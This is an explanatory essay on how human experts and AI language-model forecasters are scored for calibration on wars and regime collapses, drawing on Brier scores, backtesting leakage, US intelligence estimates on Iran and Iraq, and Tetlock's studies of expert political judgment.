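# How Well Calibrated Are Human and AI Forecasters on Fast-Moving Wars?

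## How forecasts of war are scored

When a government comes under attack, officials, analysts, journalists and traders predict whether it will fall and how soon. They are often too sure, and often sure of the outcome their own side expects. Sometimes they miss the event altogether. American estimates, for example, did not predict the revolution that was building in Iran in 1978. Over the past few years, researchers have put the same kind of question to language models (AI systems trained on text, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini) and entered them in tournaments against the best human forecasters. Researchers can test whether the models do any better on fast-moving wars, because a forecast that gives a probability and a date can be scored once the date has passed.

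The 2026 war on Iran offers a typical example. On Polymarket, a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Traders could bet on whether the Iranian regime would fall by June 30. Orrery's *Will the Iranian regime fall by June 30?* (2026), a page that tracks the market, recorded a price of 7 cents on May 2, or a 7% chance. According to the rules on CryptoSlate's *Will the Iranian regime fall by June 30?* (2026), the contract would pay only if the ruling regime collapsed or otherwise ceased to govern by the end of that day, Eastern time. A commentator's remark that the regime is finished cannot be scored, because it gives neither a date nor a probability.

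### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated when the stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of events given a 70% probability occur. Calibration can be judged only over many forecasts. If an event given a 7% probability happens, that does not show the forecast was wrong, since about one in fourteen such events should happen. Discrimination is the separate ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not.

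Forecasters are overconfident when their probabilities are closer to 0% or 100% than their record justifies, as when their 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time. Partisan overconfidence is the narrower fault of being too certain of outcomes that one's own side wants or has argued for. Detecting it requires knowing what the forecaster wanted and checking whether the errors favor that outcome. A forecaster who is equally too sure that enemies and friends will collapse is overconfident, but not in a partisan way.

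Forecasts of war are usually scored with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over the questions. Lower is better. A 90% forecast of a collapse that never comes scores 0.81, nine times the 0.09 that a 30% forecast would score. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens.

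Forecasters cannot expect to improve their scores by stating probabilities they don't believe. If an event's true probability is p and the forecaster states q, *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) gives the expected squared error as p(1 − p) + (q − p)². The first term comes from chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is zero only when q equals p.

Over a whole record the score splits into parts. Sort the forecasts into groups that share a stated probability. Then, in the form that *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) gives:

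Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty

Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and how often its events happened. Discrimination, which statisticians call "resolution", is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency. Both are averaged over all forecasts. Uncertainty is the base rate (how often events of this kind happen) multiplied by one minus the base rate.

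In an invented example, 100 governments are under attack and 20 fall within the year. A forecaster gives 70% to 20 of them, and 10 of those fall. She gives 10% to the other 80, and 10 of those fall too. Her Brier score is her calibration error (0.0085) minus her discrimination (0.0225) plus the uncertainty (0.16), which comes to 0.146. Someone who gave every government the base rate of 20% would score 0.16. Her skill score is therefore 1 − 0.146/0.16, or about 9% better than the base rate. If she corrected for her past errors by saying 50% instead of 70% and 12.5% instead of 10%, her calibration error would fall to zero and her skill score would rise to 14%. Adjusting probabilities with a formula fitted to past errors is called recalibration.

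The comparison with the base rate is easy to skip, but without it a score can mislead. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, point out that always giving the correct base rate earns a Brier score of 0.25 on coin-toss questions and 0.0475 on questions about events with a 5% chance. Most governments survive most months, even in wartime, so an average of 0.05 on questions about regime collapse looks very good but may reflect no skill.

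Many papers on AI also report expected calibration error, which is the gap between stated probability and observed frequency, averaged over the groups without squaring. For the invented forecaster it is 6 percentage points. A forecaster can have a perfect calibration error and still be useless. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope is perfectly calibrated but provides no information about who will be chosen. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else. Her calibration is worse, because one of the five front-runners, or 20%, becomes pope. Her Brier score is slightly better, at 0.0085 against 0.0099.

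### Questions with a deadline

The right forecast for a deadline question such as "Will the government fall by June 30?" drops as the deadline approaches, even if the monthly risk stays the same. If the chance of collapse is a steady 3% a month, the government survives six months with probability 0.97⁶, or about 83%, so the right forecast six months before the deadline is about 17%. If the government is still in place three months later, the right forecast is 1 − 0.97³, or about 9%. With one month left, it is 3%. A forecaster who still says 17% then has raised the implied monthly risk almost sixfold, perhaps without noticing.

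So a forecast should fall when nothing happens. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, give a formula for the decline: if the forecast starts at P and a fraction f of the time remains, it should now be 1 − (1 − P)^f. The Polymarket contract behaved roughly like this. From 7% with 59 days left, the formula gives 2.2% with 18 days left. CryptoSlate recorded 1.4% on that day, June 12. Most of the drop was the calendar, and it would be a mistake to read it as traders receiving good news about the regime's strength. (The steady risk is itself an assumption. An offensive or a ceasefire changes it overnight.)

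People are not very good at forecasting questions that resolve early if the event happens. Sempere and Lawsen describe a question on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office by April 23, 2021. The crowd's probability was far too high at the start and did not follow the curve that the passage of time alone would produce. They blame the site's scoring, which gave early forecasts full weight when a question resolved early. In their worked example, an event has a 10% chance of happening within two weeks, and otherwise the question runs for a year, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by saying 74%.

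Better scoring rules do not seem to fix the problem. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026) studied 202 active forecasters on Metaculus, another forecasting site. It compared scheduled events, such as elections, with events that could happen on any day before a deadline. Scheduled events given a 25% chance happened 23.2% of the time, while events with a deadline given the same chance happened 17.1% of the time. The gap remained when Hoga and Lehmann compared each forecaster's own forecasts on the two kinds of event and balanced the topics. They attribute it to impatience, since a forecaster who bets on an event collects the points as soon as it occurs, while one who bets against it has to wait for the deadline. They acknowledge that an ordinary bias about sudden events could produce the same gap. But on a small set of questions phrased in the negative, the forecasts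 were too low, as they would be if forecasters were impatient. Under either explanation, when a crowd gives a 25% chance of a collapse by summer, the true chance is probably lower.

### Why wars teach slowly

A forecaster whose 90% calls come true only 70% of the time is severely overconfident, but still has about a 15% chance of getting at least nine out of ten such calls right. A forecaster whose 90% calls do come true 90% of the time has about a 7% chance of getting seven or fewer right. Fifty independent calls would be enough to tell the two apart, since the overconfident forecaster would get 90% of them right less than once in a thousand tries. But few people have made fifty confident public calls about the fall of governments.

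Telling two forecasters apart is harder than spotting one bad one. In Aldous's simulated contests of 100 questions, a forecaster whose probabilities were typically off by 10 percentage points beat one who was off by 15 only about three times in four. In one simulated contest with 300 entrants, the winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate. The best forecasters gave nearly the same answers and so got nearly the same score, while the scores of the larger number of slightly worse forecasters varied more, and a few of them got lucky. *Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark for AI forecasters, estimates that it takes between 2,200 and 15,500 forecasts to have an 80% chance of telling a forecaster from the market when the real gap is small (0.003 to 0.008 in its simulations).

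Those figures assume that questions are independent, but questions about the same war are not. Whether the capital falls, whether the president flees and whether the army splits may all depend on the same week of fighting. *Forecasting Competitions with Correlated Events* (Frongillo, Lladser and colleagues, 2023) shows that any number of perfectly linked events provide no more information than one event, and that each block of linked events counts as one. The paper also gives an example in which a single hidden fact decides whether every event in a set has a 25% or a 75% chance, with both equally likely. The right forecast beforehand is 50% for every event, but a forecaster who gives it will lose either to a rival who said 25% every time or to one who said 75%. In a war, the hidden fact might be the army's loyalty, and the rivals might be partisans of the two sides. One side's partisans would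 then get a better Brier score for that war than the forecaster who said 50%.

Published comparisons do not always allow for this. The statistical tests in *ForecastBench* (2024), an ongoing benchmark of AI forecasters, treat every question as independent. Its developers acknowledge that this may make differences between models look more certain than they are, though they suggest that the variety of their topics reduces the problem somewhat. Questions about a single country at war lack that variety.

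### Getting a probability out of a language model

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among them, but the simplest way to get a forecast from it is to ask for one. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) includes instructions for doing this in steps. The model first writes and answers a question about how often similar events have happened. It then receives the event, today's date, the number of days left and the base rate from its answer, and returns a probability between 0 and 100%.

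Another method uses token probabilities. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) used both approaches. The model gave a yes or no with a rating from 1 to 10, which the researchers rescaled to a probability, and they also averaged the probabilities of the tokens in its answer. The token average measures how sure the model was of its wording, which is quite different from the chance that, for example, a government falls.

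A model's forecast can depend on how the question is asked. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) reviews studies in which models' stated confidence is often too high. One proposed reason is that developers grade answers as simply right or wrong, so guessing scores better than admitting doubt. Requiring a model to assign a probability to every possible answer, with the probabilities adding up to 1, improved scores on several sets of questions and worsened them on others. Repeated runs can also give different forecasts, so researchers often average several. A score for "GPT" or "Claude" therefore applies to the model together with its prompt and any search tools it had, and the term "AI forecaster" covers that combination.

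### Leakage

Because wars are few, researchers can test models on past ones, a practice called backtesting. They pick a past date, ask the model to forecast from there, and score the forecast immediately. Backtesting is vulnerable to leakage, where the model has access to the answers during the test. In *Hindcast*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) identify two ways this happens. The model's search tool can return reports written after the event, and its training data may already contain the outcome.

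Date filters on search engines do not keep out all later information. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) searched Google for 393 old Metaculus questions, with the filter set to the day each question opened. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained major later information, and for 41%, a page gave away the answer. A model's Brier score was about 0.11 with the leaky pages and 0.24 with clean ones, hardly better than the 0.25 it would get by always saying 50%. Some leaks are subtle. For "Will there be a US-Iran war by 2024?", asked as of October 2021, the filter let through a CNN timeline of the conflict that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, which implied that the answer was no.

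A question's inclusion in a test can also reveal its answer. Paleka and colleagues found "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" in a set limited to questions that had already resolved. The question could not resolve to "no" before 2036, so the answer had to be "yes."

Models may already have learned the outcomes of past questions in training, so researchers have tried telling them to use only what was public before a certain date. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Simulated Ignorance Fails* on nine models and 477 questions, some resolved before every model's training data ended and some after. The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions. It worked worst in politics and geopolitics, where it closed only a third of the gap, compared with 91% in business. Human forecasters found the two sets about equally hard (0.232 and 0.243). The models'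 written reasoning rarely mentioned anything after the cutoff, so it gave little sign of the problem. Models trained to reason at length mentioned later information even less often but had a larger gap.

The individual cases in the study vary in strength as evidence of leakage. Gemini 2.5 Flash, told to use nothing later than January 1, 2023, gave a 100% chance that a new country would join NATO that year and cited the parliaments that had ratified. That is hard to explain except by leakage. Li and colleagues also contrast Gemini's 4% forecast of a lasting ceasefire in Ukraine by the start of 2024, which did not happen, with its 45% forecast of one between Israel and Lebanon by the start of 2025, which did. This comparison is weaker evidence, because a careful forecaster could have said 4% from base rates alone, and the Lebanon ceasefire came before the January 2025 cutoff that the study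 lists for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Zhang and Stadie (2026) prove in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that better scores before a model's training cutoff than after it cannot by themselves establish leakage, because the model also has more legitimate knowledge about the months near its cutoff. Four of five leading models showed the same pattern on questions that had all resolved after their training ended. A sudden jump in error at the cutoff would be evidence of leakage, since legitimate knowledge should become outdated gradually. Li and colleagues report such jumps at September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and at January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2, which is the best support for their interpretation.

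Even slight leakage can greatly improve a model's measured accuracy. Suppose that, without leakage, a model would have given 30% to a collapse that then happened, for a squared error of 0.49. If a faint memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 65%, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.12. Zhang and Stadie's model also implies that leakage inflates accuracy most when the outcome surprised people and was heavily covered, and the sudden fall of a government is both surprising and heavily covered.

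That leaves questions whose answers did not exist when the model was trained. Paleka and colleagues advise allowing a few months after a model's stated training cutoff, because stated cutoffs are unreliable, and note that only the release date is a firm limit. For wars this means waiting for new ones, or replaying very recent ones against a frozen archive, as Ye and colleagues do with old Reddit posts. Even on a live question, a model with a search tool can look up the price on Polymarket, repeat it, and score exactly as well as the market. Paleka and colleagues would give the model the price and measure only how much its forecast improves on that price.

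## American estimates of Iran in 1978 and Iraq in 2003

In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2011), the political scientist Robert Jervis studied two American intelligence failures. In 1978, analysts believed that the Shah of Iran, an ally, was secure, but a revolution drove him out within months. The CIA asked Jervis to work out why its analysts had missed the revolution. In 2002, analysts believed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear program. After the invasion of March 2003, inspectors found neither the weapons nor the program.

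### The Shah's last year

In January 1978, police fired on seminary students in the Iranian city of Qom, and protests against Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, who had reigned since 1941, spread from city to city. The table below compares the main American judgments about his prospects with events in Iran at the time. Most of the wording comes from two accounts of the intelligence failure, Balzer's *Policy, Perception, and Misperception* (2019) and Lim's *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran*. The rest comes from Adamick's *Iran*, an appraisal by a major for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA, the Pentagon's intelligence service), and the CIA's *Intelligence Estimates on Iran* (1984), a memo to the agency's director. Event dates follow the chronology in the Wilson Center's *The Carter Administration and the "Arc of Crisis"*.

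| Date and agency | Judgment | Quoted from | Events in Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1978, CIA | Iran "is not in a revolutionary or even a 'prerevolutionary' situation" | Balzer | Aug. 19: arson at a cinema in Abadan kills about 430 people and sets off riots |
| Aug. 16, DIA | No threat to the Shah's rule; he will use force if he needs to | Adamick | Aug. 11: martial law in Isfahan |
| Sept. 11, State Department | The Shah may have to abdicate by 1985, at odds of less than 50-50 | Balzer | Sept. 8: troops kill scores of protesters in Tehran |
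| September, DIA | The Shah is likely "to remain actively in power over the next ten years" | Lim | Sept. 4: 200,000 people demonstrate in Tehran |
| Sept. 27, CIA briefing for senators | The Shah "will probably meet the challenge" | CIA | Oct. 1: one-day national strike |
| Sept. 29, joint memorandum | No immediate danger, but "considerable question" about the next 18 to 24 months | Balzer | Nov. 5: rioting in Tehran; a military government follows |
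| Late November, several agencies | The Shah might fall, probably to a military regime | CIA | Jan. 16, 1979: the Shah leaves. Feb. 11: the last government he appointed falls |

Some agencies were less wrong than others. Analysts at the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research were more pessimistic about the Shah's prospects than the CIA throughout, even though the bureau, according to Lim, had no Iran specialist. In January they had written that the Shah's religious opponents might be in their strongest position since 1963. Their estimate of "less than 50-50" is the closest thing to a number in the whole record. The House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence* notes that by spring two daily summaries for officials gave the impression that the Shah was losing control. In September, the CIA's daily summary reported signs of low morale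 in the army but still stressed that the Shah and his soldiers could cope.

The agencies never finished their 1978 National Intelligence Estimate on Iran, which would have been the intelligence community's formal joint judgment. The August 23 draft was titled "Iran: Continuity Through 1985." CIA director Stansfield Turner shelved it in September because, Balzer writes, it predicted that the Shah would stay in power for another ten years despite clear signs of trouble. The agency formally abandoned it on February 1, 1979, the day Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the leader of the revolution, returned from exile.

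The ten-year forecasts were rash even if the revolution was unforeseeable. If the Shah had run a risk of only 5% a year of losing power from any cause, his chance of lasting ten years would have been 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. He also had cancer, which French doctors had apparently found years earlier and he had ordered them to keep secret. He died in July 1980. The 1984 memo remarks on how little medical analysis the agencies had done on a man so central to their forecasts.

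### A belief that only the collapse could refute

Jervis concluded that misread reports were a smaller part of the problem than the general picture of Iran that analysts had held before the crisis. The Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, a review of his book, describes the central error as circular reasoning. Spelled out, it ran roughly as follows:

1. The Shah is a strong ruler with a large army, and his government has put down protests by force before.
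2. If protests ever threatened his throne, he would crack down.
3. He has not cracked down.
4. Therefore the protests do not threaten his throne.

The conclusion depended on the second step, which the Shah's history did little to support. According to Balzer, the Shah fled the country in the middle of the 1953 coup that restored his power. In 1963, when Khomeini's followers filled the streets, the prime minister gave the order to shoot while the Shah kept out of it. Both times other people had acted firmly for him, and in 1978 nobody did.

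The belief was also almost impossible to correct in time. Each week of restraint reassured the analysts that the threat to the Shah was small. They could be proved wrong only if he held back in a plainly mortal crisis, and by then it was too late to save his rule. Jervis wrote in his report for the CIA that only events that "actually shook the foundations of the regime" could have brought such beliefs into question. When the Shah did act harshly, the analysts took it as a sign of strength. Adamick cited martial law in Isfahan as an example of the Shah's determination to keep order.

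Analysts assumed that the Shah would crack down if he were in mortal danger, and an example with invented figures shows how much that assumption mattered. Suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance that he is in mortal danger. She puts the chance of a crackdown at 90% if he is and 10% if he isn't. When she sees restraint, Bayes' rule lowers her estimate of the danger from 10% to about 1%. If she instead knows that he is indecisive, and puts the chance of a crackdown at only 20% even in mortal danger, the same restraint lowers her estimate only to 9%. The analysts treated the Shah's restraint as strong evidence that he was safe, when it was very weak evidence.

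They also assumed that the opposition was too divided to last. Very few people were in a position to challenge either belief, since the CIA had two analysts on Iranian politics and two on its economy. That autumn, doubts did surface about the army's obedience, which was the right thing to question. In a later estimate, which the Wilson Center reproduces, the drafters noted that ordinary soldiers came largely from the same poor groups as the demonstrators. They were unsure how long soldiers would obey orders to fire on demonstrators just to protect the Shah.

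### Three forecasts about Iraq

American predictions about Iraq came in three separate sets, made by different people and with quite different records, though people often speak of a single intelligence failure.

The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 stated with high confidence that "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons." It also judged that Iraq would probably have a nuclear weapon within the decade if nobody stopped the program. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Postwar Findings about Iraq's WMD Programs and Links to Terrorism* (2006) found that the results of inspections after the invasion did not support these judgments. The reasoning was similar in many ways to the reasoning about the Shah. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and hidden weapons work from inspectors in the 1990s, so when collectors found little, analysts concluded that Saddam Hussein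 was hiding it well, though collectors would also have found little if Iraq had no weapons.

Some judgments in the estimate hold up better. The Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012) quotes Paul Pillar, who was the senior intelligence officer for the region when the estimate was written. He points out that the agencies thought Saddam unlikely to use such weapons against the United States, or give them to terrorists, unless the Americans invaded. The State Department's intelligence bureau also dissented from the nuclear judgment.

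The second set of forecasts came from officials and advocates of the war, who predicted that it would be short and cheap. Kenneth Adelman, a former Reagan administration official, wrote in the *Washington Post* in February 2002 that liberating Iraq would be "a cakewalk." Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told troops a year later that the length of a war was unknowable, but that it could last "six days, six weeks," and he doubted it would last six months. Vice President Dick Cheney said on television, four days before the invasion, that Iraqis would greet the Americans as liberators. Rumsfeld's deputy, Paul Wolfowitz, told Congress that Iraq could finance its own reconstruction "relatively soon."

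Adelman and others who expected an easy war in Iraq were right about how quickly the government would fall, but badly wrong about what followed. Baghdad fell on April 9, 2003, three weeks after the invasion began. An insurgency and then a sectarian war followed. American troops stayed until December 2011, nearly 4,500 of them died, and the United States spent about $60 billion on reconstruction. A forecaster who listened to Adelman would have done better than one who listened to most skeptics on whether Saddam's government would fall by the summer, but terribly on whether American troops would be out within two years.

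The third set consists of two papers that the National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, completed in January 2003. Pillar was responsible for one of them, *Principal Challenges in Post-Saddam Iraq* (2003). The website 911plus reproduces its main judgments from a history of the war by Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor. According to the paper, building a democracy would be "a long, difficult and probably turbulent process." Iraqi society was deeply divided, with "a significant chance" that groups would fight one another unless an occupying force stopped them, but the country was unlikely to split apart. These judgments stand up well. However, *Principal Challenges* also listed the weakness of political Islam in Iraq among the country's advantages, and a coalition led by Shia Islamist parties won the most seats in the elections of 2005.

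In 2007, when the Senate was about to publish its review of these papers, President George W. Bush remarked that he had been warned about many things, some of which happened and some of which did not, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush was told twice of Iraq challenges*. The reply was convenient, but it makes a fair point about scoring, because a long list of possible problems will contain some that occur. Crediting the papers properly would require counting the warnings that did not come true and knowing how likely each warning was supposed to be.

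### Did the errors follow political sides?

On the surface, both errors followed political wishes. Analysts were too sure that the Shah would survive when Washington needed him, and Bush administration officials were too sure that the Iraq war they wanted would be easy. Several pieces of evidence support a political explanation of the Iran failure. The CIA's 1984 memo cites heavy reliance on Savak, the Shah's secret police, for information about his opponents as a cause. UPI's *Pointing the Finger*, a news story on the House investigation, quotes an analyst who said that until recently "you couldn't give away intelligence on Iran."

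The evidence of political influence on the weapons estimate is more mixed. The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) compares it with earlier estimates and finds a shift that suggests political influence without proving it. Rovner (2012) goes further and blames pressure from policymakers for turning worst-case scenarios into official judgments. But the agencies refused to endorse the administration's claim of an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda, although officials wanted that endorsement at least as much. Three months after the estimate, they also produced pessimistic papers about the occupation. French and German intelligence services also believed that Iraq was hiding some weapons, even though their governments opposed the war.

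Partisan overconfidence therefore fits the Iraq war's advocates best. They had argued for the invasion, they were certain, and nearly all their errors about the aftermath were on the optimistic side. It fits the weapons analysts less well, because people who did not want a war made the same mistake. The Iran analysts fall somewhere in between. They shared their government's view of the Shah, but it is hard to tell whether they believed he was strong because Washington wanted him to be or because he had stayed on the throne for 37 years.

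### "A serious possibility"

None of these judgments can receive a Brier score, because the analysts expressed them in words and the score requires numerical probabilities. The CIA had known about this problem for decades. Sherman Kent's *Words of Estimative Probability* describes a National Intelligence Estimate he helped produce in March 1951, on whether the Soviet bloc would invade Yugoslavia that year. The estimators wrote that an attack "should be considered a serious possibility." A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Kent what odds that meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. The official was startled, because he and his staff had assumed the odds were much lower.

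Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence what odds they had meant. The lowest answer was about 20 to 80 and the highest 80 to 20, with the rest spread in between. The invasion never happened, so the same sentence gave a squared error of 0.04 for the member who meant 20%, 0.42 for Kent, and 0.64 for the member who meant 80%.

Kent's remedy was a table that gave each phrase a range of probabilities: 87% to 99% for "almost certain," 63% to 87% for "probable," 40% to 60% for "chances about even," 20% to 40% for "probably not," and 2% to 12% for "almost certainly not." Many of his colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets," resisted because they thought such precision was bogus, and he gave up on making the table official. David Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed how people understood such words and found general agreement about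 "probable" and its near equivalents but much disagreement about others.

On Kent's scale, the senators who heard in September 1978 that the Shah "will probably meet the challenge" were hearing 63% to 87%, for a squared error between 0.40 and 0.76. But there is no sign that the briefers were using Kent's scale, and they set no date. Two days later, the joint memorandum spoke of "considerable question" about the Shah's survival. Both could be honest renderings of the same 70%. (Traders who bet in 2026 on the fall of the Islamic Republic, the government that this revolution created, at least had to name a price.)

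Kent also insisted that analysts separate facts from judgments. His example was a briefing officer who sees a new airfield in a photograph. The officer can state its location as fact, but should say that it is "almost certainly" military, because that part is an inference. The sentence "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" broke this rule by stating an inference as fact, which left policymakers with no indication of how sure the analysts were.

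### How much better could the analysts have done?

Richard Betts, another political scientist, argued in 1978 that some intelligence failures are inevitable because the evidence on important questions is usually ambiguous and remedies for one kind of error produce another. An agency that warns more often will miss fewer attacks and revolutions, but it will also raise more false alarms, and its readers will eventually stop listening. Betts also thought that the leaders who receive intelligence usually make the worst mistakes. He wrote that "intelligence failure is political and psychological more often than organizational."

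According to Balzer, Khomeini had expected the Shah to use force in the end and was surprised to be swept into power. It seems harsh to blame analysts in Washington for an assumption that the leader of the revolution shared. The Shah's own government, with police informers all over the country, did not foresee its fall either. But by September 1978, Balzer argues, the reports reaching the White House were alarming enough to justify a rethink, yet officials held no policy meeting on Iran between late August and late October.

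Betts's defense justifies the failure to predict the revolution much better than it justifies the confidence that there would be none. An analyst who could not foresee the Shah's fall could still have seen that ten years is a long time for any autocrat to stay in power, or that nobody had tested the assumption that he would use force. Betts took a similar view of Iraq in a 2007 article. He thought no responsible analyst could have concluded in 2002 that Iraq had no hidden weapons, but that the estimators should have made clear how little direct evidence they had.

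Jervis found serious faults in the analysis, but thought better work would have made the judgments less certain, not fundamentally different. That would be a large improvement by the Brier score. If the weapons analysts were really 95% confident, their squared error was 0.90. At 70%, which still favors the wrong answer, it would have been 0.49. A 5% forecast of the Shah's fall scores 0.90, and a 20% forecast scores 0.64.

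Jervis chose these two cases because they were failures, so they cannot show how well calibrated American intelligence was in general. Correct forecasts that an allied autocrat will stay in power do not get post-mortems. In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting numerical forecasts from experts, whether or not they proved right, early enough to include the fall of the Soviet Union.

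## Tetlock's experts and the fall of the Soviet Union

In the early 1980s, Americans who advised on the Soviet Union split into two confident camps. *Ignore confident forecasters* (Brand, 2007) summarizes Tetlock's view of them: liberals were sure that President Ronald Reagan was a dangerous idiot, and conservatives were sure that the Soviet Union was permanent. Mikhail Gorbachev became leader in 1985, loosened censorship and allowed contested elections. The Communist Party lost power in August 1991, and the country broke up that December.

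Hardly any liberals or conservatives had predicted Gorbachev's reforms, but both could explain them afterward. Conservatives said Reagan's military pressure had forced the Soviets to change. Liberals said the failing economy would have produced a reformer anyway. According to an essay published on Alf Duran Corner, each side had half of the explanation. Liberals were more willing to believe that Gorbachev sincerely wanted reform, while conservatives were more willing to see communism's flaws. Few people held both views, and the collapse is hard to explain without both.

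Tetlock called this way of arguing an "outcome-irrelevant learning structure," because the arguer can take any result as confirming what they already thought. Jervis had found that only the Shah's fall could have refuted the analysts' picture of Iran, but Tetlock's experts on the Soviet Union kept their theories even after it collapsed.

Tetlock therefore decided to collect predictions that could be checked, and to wait. He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*.

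### What the experts had to predict

Tetlock recruited 284 people whose professions included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, according to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*. They were economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists, and they took part anonymously. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts. Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* gives the number as about 28,000. The two counts probably describe the same data, since most questions had three possible answers, each with its own probability, and a third of 82,361 is about 27,450.

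The three answers were usually that something would stay about the same, go up or go down. An expert might give 50% to unchanged inflation, 30% to higher and 20% to lower. For quantities such as economic growth, "about the same" meant within half a standard deviation of the recent value. If growth follows a bell curve, about 38% of outcomes fall within that band, 31% above it and 31% below it. Someone who knew nothing and gave each answer a one-third chance would therefore do fairly well. Tetlock called this the chimp strategy, after a chimpanzee throwing darts.

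Tetlock compared the experts with random guessing, with simple rules such as "the recent trend will continue," with statistical models, and with psychology undergraduates at Berkeley. The experts also answered questions outside their own fields.

Tschoegl and Armstrong report that the experts did little or no better than informed people from other fields, and often did worse than the chimp on the three-way questions. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports that simple rules that extended the recent past did better than the experts, and the statistical models did much better. The students came last, behind the chimp. So a little knowledge helped a good deal, but further expertise helped very little. Bayesian Investor quotes Tetlock's summary that, beyond a minimum, expertise "translates less into forecasting accuracy than it does into overconfidence."

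Tetlock says in a Knowledge at Wharton interview, *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, that when experts were 90% sure of something, it happened about 70% of the time. The expected Brier score of such forecasts is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81, or 0.25, no better than saying 50% every time. Had the experts said 70%, they would have scored a better 0.21, so their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit of their knowledge. About 15% of the events that they gave little or no chance happened anyway, according to a review quoted in Iowa City Public Library's *Superforecasting*.

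### "I was almost right"

In the late 1980s, Tetlock asked specialists what would become of the Soviet Communist Party and of white minority rule in South Africa over the next five years or so. Nearly half of the Soviet specialists expected the party to be firmly in power in 1993, and the experts on South Africa were about as evenly split on whether a harsh white government would still be ruling in 1994. President F. W. de Klerk released Nelson Mandela in 1990, and Mandela won the presidency in the April 1994 election. Political violence killed thousands of South Africans in those years, but the civil war many feared did not happen.

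Tetlock then went back to the experts and asked how they interpreted the results. Those who had been wrong rarely said their theory was wrong and instead relied on a few defenses.

The most common defense was that the predicted outcome had nearly happened. Experts who had expected the Communist Party to survive pointed to August 1991, when hard-liners detained Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. They argued that the party might have held on if the plotters had been more resolute and sober, or the soldiers more willing to fire on the crowd. Experts who had expected white rule in South Africa to last said that only the lucky pairing of de Klerk and Mandela had prevented it.

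Others said that only the timing was off and that the outcome, as Tschoegl and Armstrong put it, "hasn't come about yet." Someone who had expected a return to hard-line rule in Moscow by 1993 could point to Vladimir Putin ten years later. Still others said that they had made the right mistake, since it was safer to overestimate the Soviet Union than to underestimate it. That may well be good advice for a president, but a forecaster can recommend caution without inflating a probability.

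The experts' defenses have some merit, because the coup was a close call and a 1988 forecast can be reasonable and still fail. But the experts used them selectively. If the coup nearly succeeded, then the experts who had predicted the party's fall were nearly wrong, and they seldom mentioned it. Tetlock subtitled a 1998 paper on the subject "I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right." Bad luck also cannot explain the whole record. Over thousands of forecasts, near misses should help as often as they hurt, so they would not make well-calibrated 90% forecasts come true only 70% of the time.

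Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds. Before the outcome was known, he asked them how likely it was if their own view of the country was correct, and if a rival view was. Bayes' rule then gives how far each expert should move. Suppose an expert is 75% sure that the Soviet system is unshakable. She gives the party an 80% chance of surviving if she is right and 20% if her rivals are right. When the party falls, her confidence in her view should drop from 75% to 43%. According to Collins, Tetlock found in *Expert Political Judgment* that one group of experts moved only 19% of the prescribed distance, which would leave her at 69%. Another group moved 59% of the way, which would leave her at 56%. In some exercises, members of the more stubborn group became surer of the theory that had just failed.

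### Hedgehogs and foxes

Tetlock called the stubborn group hedgehogs and the others foxes. The names come from a line by the Greek poet Archilochus, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin made famous: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs confidently explain the world through a single favorite theory, while foxes borrow from several and are more comfortable with doubt. Tetlock placed the experts by their answers to a questionnaire about how they think, and most fell somewhere between the two.

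Foxes beat hedgehogs on both calibration and discrimination, and what the experts believed mattered much less. Tetlock found no real difference between most of the groups he compared, according to the Long Now Foundation's (2007) summary of his talk. Conservatives did about as well as liberals, and optimists about as well as pessimists. In the interview, Tetlock lists libertarian, socialist and environmentalist hedgehogs, who have in common only that each is confident in a single idea.

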